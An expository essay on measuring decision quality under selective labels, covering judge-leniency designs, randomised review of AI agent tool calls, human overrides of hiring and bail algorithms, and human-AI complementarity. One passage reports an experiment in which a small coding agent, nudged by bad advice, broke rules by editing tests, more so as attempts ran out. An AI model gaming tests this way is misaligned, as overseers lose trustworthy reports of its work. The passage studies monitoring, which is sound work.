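The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this in bail cases, where we learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample.

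The problem also affects systems that learn from past decisions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which a model accepts only one kind of applicant, and all of them succeed. The model's later data can't show whether the applicants it turned away would have succeeded too.

One way to estimate how rejected applicants would have done is to look at accepted applicants with similar files. The estimate will be too high if the recruiter rejected people because of something the files leave out, such as a careless cover letter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that such unrecorded information makes selective labels harder to deal with.

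The fix can fail even when the files contain everything the recruiter saw. If recruiters never invite applicants without a degree, the files include no invited applicants without a degree to compare with the rejected ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail even with complete files, and suggest using the experts' agreement to fill the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes the assumption behind this, that the kinds of cases experts consistently reject would have turned out badly. That may be reasonable for doctors who agree on a diagnosis, but recruiters could also agree because they share a prejudice.

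### Random assignment to reviewers

A firm can compare reviewers fairly by assigning applications to them at random. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 5,000 applications over a year and each invite 2,000 people. Ana invites 1,350 suitable applicants and Ben invites 1,200. The two sets of applications should contain about the same number of suitable applicants, so Ana wrongly declined about 150 fewer than Ben did. She also invited 150 fewer unsuitable applicants. The firm can conclude this without knowing how any rejected applicant would have done.

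The comparison assumes that the assignment is random. Chyn and colleagues mention two ways this assumption can fail in courts: some judges work only at certain times, and some specialise in certain kinds of cases. In this example, the comparison also assumes that the recruiters don't affect how applicants perform later, for instance by coaching the ones they invite.

### Lenient and strict reviewers

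Reviewers who receive similar cases often make very different decisions. Chyn and colleagues cite a 1932 study from New Jersey in which the most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of the convicted defendants randomly assigned to him, while the most lenient imprisoned 33.6%. Researchers can use such differences to estimate the effect of a decision on borderline cases, and at least 136 studies have done so.

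Suppose two recruiters each receive 5,000 applications at random. The lenient one invites 2,500 people, of whom 1,400 are suitable. The strict one invites 2,000, of whom 1,250 are suitable. The estimate is

(1,400 − 1,250) / (2,500 − 2,000) = 30%

So about 30% of the applicants whom only the lenient recruiter would invite are suitable. If the firm thinks an interview is worthwhile when an applicant has a 25% chance of being suitable, the strict recruiter should invite more people.

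The same division can measure the effect of overrides. If one manager overrides an agent 400 more times than another on 10,000 similar invoices and has 100 fewer errors, every four extra overrides prevented about one error.

Besides random assignment, the method needs two assumptions. The exclusion condition requires that reviewers affect outcomes only through the decision being studied. It fails if the judge who decides on detention also decides whether the defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. Monotonicity requires that the lenient recruiter would invite everyone the strict one invites. It fails if the strict recruiter is more open to foreign diplomas and so invites some candidates the lenient one would not. Chyn and colleagues describe a weaker version of monotonicity that allows some such cases.

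Monotonicity is plausible when reviewers see the same things and differ only in how they weigh errors. In Chyn and colleagues' model, a judge detains a defendant if the probability of misconduct is at least

b / (a + b + c)

where a is the cost of releasing someone who then misbehaves, b is the cost of detaining someone who wouldn't have, and c is the benefit of detaining someone who would have. With a = 1 and c = 0, a judge with b = 1 detains at 50% and one with b = 3 detains at 75%. The first judge detains everyone the second would. But if one judge is better at spotting risk, each may detain people the other would release.

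A related method, called contraction, compares a system with the strict recruiter. The firm takes the lenient recruiter's 2,500 invitations, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 500 people the system scores lowest. If the remaining 2,000 include 1,300 suitable applicants, the system has done better than the strict recruiter, who found 1,250 with the same number of invitations. The method can't test whether the system would have found good applicants among those the lenient recruiter declined.

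### Random access to the recommendation

A firm can also show the recommendation in some cases and hide it in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) developed this method for a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received a risk assessment at randomly selected bail hearings. Judges made the final decision in every case, so the method suits settings where the law requires a human decision.

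Applied to shortlisting, the trial might give these results:

| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Invited and suitable | 1,200 | 1,250 | +50 |
| Invited and unsuitable | 800 | 650 | −150 |
| Declined, suitability unknown | 3,000 | 3,100 | +100 |

Wrong invitations fell by 150. Both groups should contain about the same number of suitable applicants, so 50 more right invitations means 50 fewer wrong rejections. Showing the score therefore prevented 200 errors, or 4% of decisions. The error rate fell from 32% to 28% if each group contained 2,000 suitable applicants, or from 52% to 48% if each contained 3,000. The firm can't tell how many applicants were suitable, but the error rate fell by 4 percentage points in either case.

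Ben-Michael and colleagues assume that access is random and that every case has some chance of being assigned to each condition. They also assume that access affects the outcome only through the decision, which would fail if a judge told a defendant about the score and the defendant behaved differently as a result. Finally, they assume that access in one case does not influence decisions in others. A recruiter who sees thousands of scores may learn what the system favours and start using the same criteria when the score is hidden. The trial would then underestimate the system's effect.

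Sometimes the variation arises without a trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others.

None of this shows whether the recruiter should be there at all, because she decides in both groups. Suppose the system, like the recruiter, would have invited 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants whose scores were hidden, and 1,800 people were on both lists. Of the 200 people only she invited, 90 were suitable. Of the 200 only the system would have invited, the number suitable is unknown and could be anywhere from 0 to 200. Full automation could therefore have found 90 fewer suitable applicants or up to 110 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive the narrowest limits that can be calculated from the data, and in their trial these were tight enough to be informative. When the limits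 are too wide, the only way to find out is to let the system's selection take effect in some randomly chosen cases.

### Random review at each step

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomly selected which of an AI agent's tool calls were reviewed. Each time the agent proposed a call, such as looking up a customer or cancelling an order, there was a 50% chance that a reviewer would check it. Otherwise, the agent carried it out directly. The reviewer, a second AI model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question or reply to the customer or user.

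One task can contain many calls, so one set of tasks provides evidence about many kinds of review. The researchers estimated three quantities, shown here for calls that cancel an order.

| Quantity | With review | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one review when later reviews stay random | A reviewer checks this cancellation, and chance decides about later calls | The agent carries out this cancellation directly, and chance decides about later calls |
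| Effect of one review with none afterwards | A reviewer checks this cancellation and nothing later | The agent carries out this cancellation and all later calls directly |
| Gain from a review policy | A reviewer checks every cancellation and no other call | A reviewer never checks anything |

The effect of a single review can depend heavily on whether a later review could catch the same mistake. If the agent is about to look up the wrong customer, one review may be the only chance to catch the error, or a later review may catch it anyway. The gain from a review policy also isn't just the sum of the effects of single reviews, because each review can change which calls the agent makes next.

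Estimating the first quantity requires few assumptions beyond random assignment. It is essentially the average outcome after reviewed calls minus the average after unreviewed ones. To reduce noise, Sawarni and colleagues also trained a model to predict each outcome with and without a review. They then gave each call one of two scores:

reviewed: predicted effect + 2 × (outcome − prediction with review)

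not reviewed: predicted effect − 2 × (outcome − prediction without review)

The outcome is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The 2 comes from dividing by the probability of one half. The average score is the estimated effect.

This method works even if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the model predicts 70% success with a review and 60% without, but the true rate is 70% either way. Reviewed calls score 0.10 on average, and unreviewed calls score 0.10 − 2 × 0.10, or −0.10. The overall average is zero, which is correct because reviews don't change the success rate.

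The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few tasks happen to follow the required pattern. In a task with ten calls, the chance that none gets a review is one in 1,024. Sawarni and colleagues therefore assumed that the effect of a review depends in a simple way on recorded facts, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call failed. If that assumption is wrong, the estimates and their intervals may be wrong too.

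### Customer service and phone tasks

In the customer service test, Sawarni and colleagues ran 2,280 tasks in which an agent based on GPT-5 nano handled requests from simulated shoppers under a store's rules. On average, reviews helped both for tool calls that looked something up and for those that changed something. The effect was clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing items, but inconclusive for changing payments and searching the catalogue.

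With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the agent, reviewing lookups had almost no effect on average. Reviewing lookups of account details still helped, so an average over a broad category can hide a useful trigger.

The researchers also estimated the gains from nine review policies for GPT-5 nano, each of which reviewed only one group of calls. All nine estimates were positive. To check them, the researchers ran each policy 456 times. All nine gains were positive again, and eight fell within the intervals estimated from the randomised data. This is good evidence that the estimation method works on this task. It is weaker evidence for each separate policy, because all nine gains are measured against the same baseline of never reviewing. If the baseline runs went badly by chance, all nine gains would be inflated.

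The phone test had 33 tools for tasks such as sending messages and setting reminders, and its scoring gave partial credit. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing "time and calculations" calls added an estimated 1.8 points, but the result was inconclusive (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that category, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time added an estimated 6.9 points (interval 1.2 to 12.6).

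The timestamp result may be partly luck. Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects for 49 groups of calls without correcting the intervals for multiple comparisons. Even if reviews had no effect in any group, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals to exclude zero. A simple correction would widen the timestamp interval to about −3 to 16 points, although this is stricter than necessary because the groups overlap. The researchers recommend using such results to choose candidates, then testing them in a separate trial with the comparisons fixed in advance.

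A third experiment used the same design to find when bad advice influences an agent most. After each failed attempt at a coding problem, a small agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests. The bad advice increased detected violations by 3.3 points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when only one attempt remained. The intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests monitoring an agent more closely as it runs out of attempts.

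### From AI reviewers to people

These experiments don't show how much a human reviewer would help. GPT-6 Luna is a stronger model than the agents it reviewed, and it can check thousands of calls without becoming less careful. The agents were small, and Sawarni and colleagues note that the benchmarks might be easy for more capable models. A better agent would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

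People may also miss the errors that matter most here. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible symptoms. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people checking records of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy.

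A trial with human reviewers also might not satisfy the method's assumption that reviews in one task don't affect reviews in another. A person who has just checked 50 calls may check the next one less carefully, even if it belongs to a different task. The measured effect would then apply only to reviewers with a similar workload.

### Choosing triggers from a trial

Suppose an online shop runs such a trial with its own staff as reviewers. A failed request costs the shop €20, so a review that raises the success rate by one percentage point is worth 20 cents. The figures below are invented.

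| Proposed call | Effect of one review, in points (95% interval) | Value | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | +6 (3 to 9) | €1.20 | €0.50 | Review |
| Change an address | +3 (2 to 4) | €0.60 | €1.50 | Don't review |
| Look up an order | +1 (0.2 to 1.8) | €0.20 | €0.50 | Don't review |
| Change a payment | +4 (−3 to 11) | €0.80 | €0.50 | Keep testing |
| Search the catalogue | −1 (−3 to 1) | −€0.20 | €0.50 | Don't review |

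The trial directly measures the h − p term in the cost rule, so the shop doesn't have to estimate separately how good its staff and its agent are. Reviewing cancellations is worthwhile even at the low end of the interval, where each review is worth 60 cents. Reviewing order lookups almost certainly helps, but not enough to cover the cost. Address changes cost more to review because staff have to phone the customer.

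The shop can group calls by anything it recorded before the random draw, including the agent's confidence. If reviewing low-confidence calls helps no more than reviewing the others, low confidence is a poor trigger for review, even if it predicts the agent's errors well.

These effects come from a trial in which staff reviewed half of all later calls. If the shop reviews only cancellations, other reviews will no longer catch some of the same mistakes, and staff will have more time for each check. Before adopting the policy, the shop should randomly assign whole requests to the policy or to no review, then compare the results after subtracting the cost of the reviews. This comparison measures the policy's gain without a model of how reviews interact.

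The shop could give large refunds a 90% chance of review instead of 50%, as long as it records that probability and gives more weight to the few it leaves unreviewed. Commands that could delete the customer database are too dangerous to leave unreviewed, so the shop should test them in a copy of the system. It also can't withhold a review that a customer has a legal right to request.

After choosing its triggers, the shop should keep reviewing a small random share of the other calls, perhaps 2%. Otherwise it won't notice if an update to the agent makes order lookups less reliable.

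## Field evidence on people who override recommendations

No trigger prompts a person to override a recommendation, so the results depend on how well people judge when the system is wrong. Researchers have studied this judgment using records of real decisions in hiring, bail hearings and child welfare.

### Private information or misplaced confidence

The argument for letting people override recommendations starts from their private information. A recruiter who interviews an applicant learns things that a test score leaves out. If she departs from the score only when she has learned something important, her overrides should improve on the recommendations they replace.

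A rival explanation is that people also override recommendations because of prejudice, mood or a hunch they trust too much. A recruiter may feel as sure about an applicant who charmed her as about one whose work she knows well. In that case, her overrides add errors she has no way of noticing.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, put both accounts into one model. A recruiter prefers the applicant with the highest value of

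(1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the recruiter's estimate of how good the applicant would be for the firm, and b is anything else that attracts her to the applicant, such as a shared hobby or a trait she wrongly believes makes a good worker. The weight k is 0 for a recruiter who cares only about the firm's interests and makes no such mistakes.

Suppose a test rates one applicant green, with an expected stay of 120 days, and another yellow, with an expected stay of 108 days. A recruiter enjoys talking to the yellow applicant, so b is 30 for him and 0 for the green applicant. If k is 0, she compares 120 with 108 and hires the green applicant. If k is 0.5, she compares 60 with 69 and hires the yellow one, and the firm loses 12 days. But another recruiter, whose k is 0, might hire the yellow applicant because she learned in the interview that he would probably stay 130 days, in which case the firm gains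 10 days.

Two recruiters may override a hiring test equally often for different reasons, so counting overrides can't tell them apart. In a model of hiring, recruiters override more when they have better information and also when they are more biased. The results of their hires are better evidence of the reason. If recruiters override only because of what they know, those who override most should make the best hires. If they make worse hires, bias or mistakes must be part of the reason.

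For almost any single override, researchers can't make the ideal comparison between the applicant a recruiter hired and the one she turned down, because the rejected applicant never starts work. The field studies get around this problem, known as selective labels, in different ways.

### Recruiters and a job test

Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, although they had spent their first several weeks in paid training. The researchers therefore judged hires mainly by how long they stayed.

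An outside company supplied an online test of skills, personality and reactions to job scenarios. Its algorithm rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 26% longer than workers hired without it.

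Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides within pools of applicants, each made up of everyone a recruiter was considering at one location in one month. They counted an exception for every pair in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated applicant and not the higher-rated one. The exception rate is this count divided by the largest count possible in that pool.

Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the recruiter hires four greens and one yellow. She has hired the yellow applicant ahead of six greens, which makes six exceptions. The maximum is 50, which she would reach by hiring five yellows ahead of all ten greens, so her exception rate is 6 out of 50, or 12%. The average across the real pools was 22%.

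Recruiters with higher exception rates made worse hires. Within the same location, a recruiter whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher than another's hired people whose stays were about 6% shorter. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

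This supports the rival account, but it doesn't show that recruiters had no useful information. A recruiter could make some good exceptions and still do worse overall because of the bad ones. The study also compares recruiters with each other, not with full automation, because none of the firms required recruiters to hire strictly by the test.

Another possible explanation is that some recruiters may have faced green applicants who were weak in ways the rating missed. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by comparing applicants whom a recruiter passed over, but who got a job from the same pool in a later month, with the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer.

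This is the closest the study comes to comparing both applicants directly. People who still want the job a month later may have fewer alternatives, which could also make them stay longer. However, the study found no link between the delay and worker quality.

The data also don't record job offers, so if a green applicant declined an offer and the recruiter then hired a yellow applicant, the yellow hire looks like an exception. But the result was similar in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where recruiters were less likely to run out of them.

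Recruiters might also have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires and found no evidence that recruiters who made more exceptions hired more productive people.

The result may not apply to other jobs. These workers did one simple task on their own, and the recruiters generally didn't supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues cite studies of more skilled work in which human judgement was useful. In one, reviewers of scientific proposals provided information about quality that was missing from CVs and other measures.

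### Bail judges and a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city with the algorithm itself. The judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020.

The algorithm added up points for facts such as age and previous arrests. It gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for everyone with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

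A lenient judge will release riskier people than a strict one, even if both are equally good at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would have occurred if she had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only to release more people performs the same as the algorithm in this comparison.

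The judge will have detained some of that 85%, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the people each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people who were detained.

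An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been with the algorithm. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release, although the standard error on this figure is 14 percentage points.

The averages suggest how this could happen. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. Out of every 100 defendants, about 13 were released and committed misconduct, and releasing the other 17 would have added only one or two more. If these estimates are right, the jailed defendants were less risky than the released ones. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so the difference between the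 two rates could be due to chance.

The findings depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant. In a more cautious version, the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm.

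### The judges who did better

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. Stronger evidence that judges differ in skill comes from splitting each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, because differences due to luck would not carry over from one half to the other. When a judge's earlier cases predicted a misconduct rate one point higher than the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later cases was 0.69 points higher on average.

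Identifying the judges in the better group is much harder. The average judge in the study released about 500 people. With that many, chance alone typically moves a judge's misconduct rate by about 1.6 points, which is large compared with the average gap of 2.4. Angelova and colleagues therefore report shares of judges and warn that most estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

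In the analysis of what the better judges did differently, a judge counted as high-skill if her estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is loose, since a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would meet it. The differences between the groups are best treated as tentative evidence of what better judges do differently.

High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, and for similar defendants. Of the eight characteristics the researchers examined, including experience, gender and politics, only a past career in law enforcement predicted skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but with eight comparisons, one such result could be due to chance.

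The high-skill and low-skill judges differed most clearly in how they used private information. The researchers trained a new algorithm to predict the judges' release decisions from only the facts that the original algorithm used, so it imitated the judges without their private information. The high-skill judges did better than their imitation, so their private information seems to have helped. The low-skill judges did worse than theirs, which suggests that private information made their decisions worse.

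For example, low-skill judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from pretrial officers, the staff who prepared the risk report. In a survey, low-skill judges attached far more importance than high-skill judges to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. The first premise of the argument for discretion can therefore be true of every judge even when the second is true of only a few.

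### A randomised trial in Dane County

The bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, at first seems to contradict these findings. Ben-Michael and colleagues randomly showed or hid the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about a person's criminal history. Together with a local formula, the score recommended either cash bail, which requires a deposit for release, or a signature bond, which does not. The interim data cover 1,891 people.

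| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Cases with the score hidden | Cases with the score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges who couldn't see the recommendation disagreed with it in 30% of cases, and those who could see it disagreed in 24%. Showing judges the recommendation barely changed how often they set cash bail, which was about 25% in both groups, and didn't make their decisions more accurate.

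But following the recommendations without the judges would have produced worse decisions. The counts help explain how the researchers could tell, even though nobody in the trial followed the score automatically. A decision is wrong if it sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime.

When the score was hidden from the judges, their decisions differed from its recommendation in 284 cases. In 195 of these the judge chose a signature bond, so the researchers could see whether the defendant misbehaved. In the other 89 the judge set cash bail, so they couldn't see how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. The best case for the score is that all 89 would have behaved well. Following it would then have corrected 89 errors, but it would also have meant cash bail for the other 195, which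 would have been right only for those who misbehaved. If fewer than 53 of the 195 did, the score would have made more errors than the judges overall, however the 89 would have behaved.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used both groups and more information about each case. They found that relying on the score alone would have led to significantly more errors than the judges made in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. They also tested a large language model in place of the judges, and it too did worse.

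The two court studies test different things. The Dane County recommendations were stricter than the judges' own decisions. In cases where the judges did not see the score, the algorithm recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judges set it 25% of the time. A strict recommendation leads to many unnecessary bail decisions even if the score ranks people well. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in strictness by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, but the Dane County trial did not adjust for it.

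The Dane County judges may therefore have done better mainly because they were more lenient, not because they were better at telling defendants apart. If so, the county could get much of the same benefit by making the recommendations less strict.

The finding that the score made no difference to accuracy fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds large gaps in what is known about how judges' responses to AI advice vary.

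### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

In the hiring and bail studies, nobody could identify which individual recommendations were wrong when people saw them. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a tool that showed risk scores to staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline. A software fault caused the tool to show some misestimated scores, and those scores could be identified.

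After staff began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its assessments, but they were less likely to follow it when the score was an incorrect estimate. They were therefore overriding it selectively, as one would expect if the argument for discretion is right. This agrees with the evidence from Allegheny County that Green mentions.

The likely reason is that the staff had other information about the family, and the score didn't fit it. But "wrong" here means different from the score the tool should have shown, so someone who rejects a faulty score may just be agreeing with the score the tool was designed to show. That doesn't show that she could improve on a correct score, or that her overrides made any child safer.

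People can be worth having as a check on faults even if they make a working system slightly worse. Suppose they add one error per 100 cases when a tool works properly and prevent 30 per 100 when it is faulty. They reduce total errors if the fault affects more than about 3% of cases. The bail judges who did worse than a working algorithm might have been useful if it had broken down. But an automatic test that recalculates a sample of scores would probably catch many faults more cheaply.

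### Information, feedback, incentives and ease of overriding

These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of good overrides, but they suggest what to look for.

Private information helps only if it predicts the outcome and people weigh it sensibly. Interviewing candidates may have made recruiters more confident without making them more accurate. Hoffman and colleagues cite psychological research in which interviewers overestimated their ability to judge candidates. The evidence on doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues mention a study in which most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by differences between patients. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

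People also have less private information when the system can read more. The bail scores used a short list of facts and the job test used a questionnaire, so both left out a lot. A language model that reads a whole application, including the cover letter, would leave a recruiter with less to add. Overrides of such a model could be worse than those in the older studies, though the model might also make mistakes that a questionnaire-based test can't.

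The city introduced that version of the bail tool in 2016 and stopped using it, at least temporarily, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews in early 2020. Despite its age, the tool predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

Recruiters and judges both got poor feedback on their decisions. Recruiters generally didn't work with the people they hired. Both groups also missed many of their mistakes because of selective labels: job performance is observed only for applicants who are hired, and conduct on bail only for defendants who are released.

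The feedback judges do get can mislead them. After a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, low-skill judges became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores, but the misconduct rate among those they released didn't detectably change. One case is very weak evidence about the next defendant. A yearly summary of how a judge's overrides turned out would be more useful, although it would still leave out the people she detained. Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving recruiters more feedback or tying their pay more closely to the quality of their hires, but they didn't test either.

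Incentives can make people follow a recommendation for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. In Albright's natural experiment, lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that mistakes have less serious consequences for a judge who has a recommendation to cite. If a defendant commits a crime after release, the judge can point to the algorithm's recommendation.

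Elections also seem to affect how judges use recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct changed little. A judge who follows the algorithm more often may therefore be protecting herself, so a fall in overrides does not by itself show that decisions have improved.

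The recruiters and the city's bail judges could easily override recommendations, but the city's pretrial officers could recommend an override only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. The officers did so in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention, while the judges overrode the algorithm in 18%. The approval rule may not explain the gap, because the two jobs differ.

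An employer could limit the number of exceptions a recruiter may make. Suppose she makes 20 a year. Five each bring in a worker who stays 20 days longer than the applicant she passed over, and 15 each bring in one who stays 10 days less, for a net loss of 50 days. If the firm allows her only five exceptions and she keeps the good ones, it gains 100 days. If she can't tell which are good and keeps five at random, it loses 12.5 days on average. The limit improves the result in both cases, but overriding is worthwhile only if she can tell which exceptions are good.

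A firm might prefer to limit overrides only for people who override badly. In the hiring study, a high exception rate suggested that someone was doing so. Among the bail judges, override rates did not indicate skill, so a limit based on them would have restricted good and bad judges alike. A limit based on measured results would be fairer, but it would require far more decisions per person than most firms have.

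### Fairness and goals outside the algorithm

An override that makes a decision less accurate can still be justified if it serves another legitimate aim, so a study has to measure how well the override served that aim. In the bail study, the low-skill judges might have accepted more misconduct to treat white and non-white defendants more equally.

Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so concern for racial equality doesn't explain why the others did worse. Most judges' overrides increased misconduct and widened the gap.

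When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. This weighting also allows for the possibility that judges might care more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

The comparison is fairly easy to interpret because the law required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In sentencing, a judge may also consider other things, such as how much punishment a crime deserves. If she gives a short sentence to someone with a high risk score and he commits another crime, her decision may still have been right under the law, so data on reoffending alone can't show whether such overrides are mistakes.

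Hiring falls between the two. Suppose a recruiter picks a yellow applicant over a green one because the team needs someone who speaks Portuguese. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, the language could count as part of *b*, the things that attract the recruiter but don't benefit the firm. If the firm agrees that the team needs a Portuguese speaker, the language belongs in *a*, and the firm might accept a shorter stay. If recruiters had to write down their reason before making an exception, the firm could later judge each exception by its purpose.

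## Human and AI together compared with full automation

Most of the bail judges would probably have made better decisions by following the algorithm than by overriding it. A person and an AI can still do better together than either would alone, as Ana and the shortlisting system did. But the person has to correct more errors than she introduces, which becomes harder as the AI gets more accurate.

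### The arithmetic of complementarity

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. Let H, A and T be the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Complementarity, which they call synergy, requires

T > max(H, A)

Human augmentation requires only that T > H. Ben's work on the 200 applications was augmentation without complementarity, because he did better with the system than without it but worse than the system alone.

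Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake. The AI is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 56% | 24% |
| AI wrong | 14% | 6% |

Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 94% of the time, missing only the 6% that both get wrong. The two disagree in 38% of cases. Let r be the share of the 14% in which the person's answer prevails, and s the share of the 24% in which it does. Their joint accuracy is then

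0.80 + 0.14r − 0.24s

The person improves on the AI's 80% accuracy only if she is more than 1.7 times (24/14) as likely to insist on her own answer in disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. If she insists in every disagreement, accuracy falls to 70%, and if she decides by coin toss, it falls to 75%. If she insists in 10 of the 14 disagreements where she is right and in 6 of the 24 where she is wrong, it rises to 84%.

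To do this, she needs some sign of which disagreements she is likely to be right about, such as how sure she feels. Without one, she should follow the AI every time, because it is right in 63% of their disagreements.

Independent errors are a generous assumption, because a badly written review is hard for both the person and the AI to judge. If the person were right and the AI wrong in only 4% of cases, the AI would be right and the person wrong in 14%, because the two figures always differ by the 10-point gap in accuracy. A perfect chooser would then reach only 84% accuracy, and r would have to be more than 3.5 times s.

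Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof that any fixed rule for combining two calibrated predictions can sometimes do worse than the worse of the two predictors. The only exceptions are trivial rules, such as always following the same predictor.

### A review of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 74 that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and both together. These papers included 106 experiments and 370 results. To compare results measured in different units, they used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

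| Results | Number | Together compared with the better party alone (95% interval) | Together compared with the AI alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.22 (−0.14 to 0.57) |
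| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 1.07 (0.65 to 1.49) |

On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but much better than people alone (g = 0.64). Ben's pattern is therefore common. There are signs that journals favour studies in which the AI helps people, which would inflate the measured gain over people alone.

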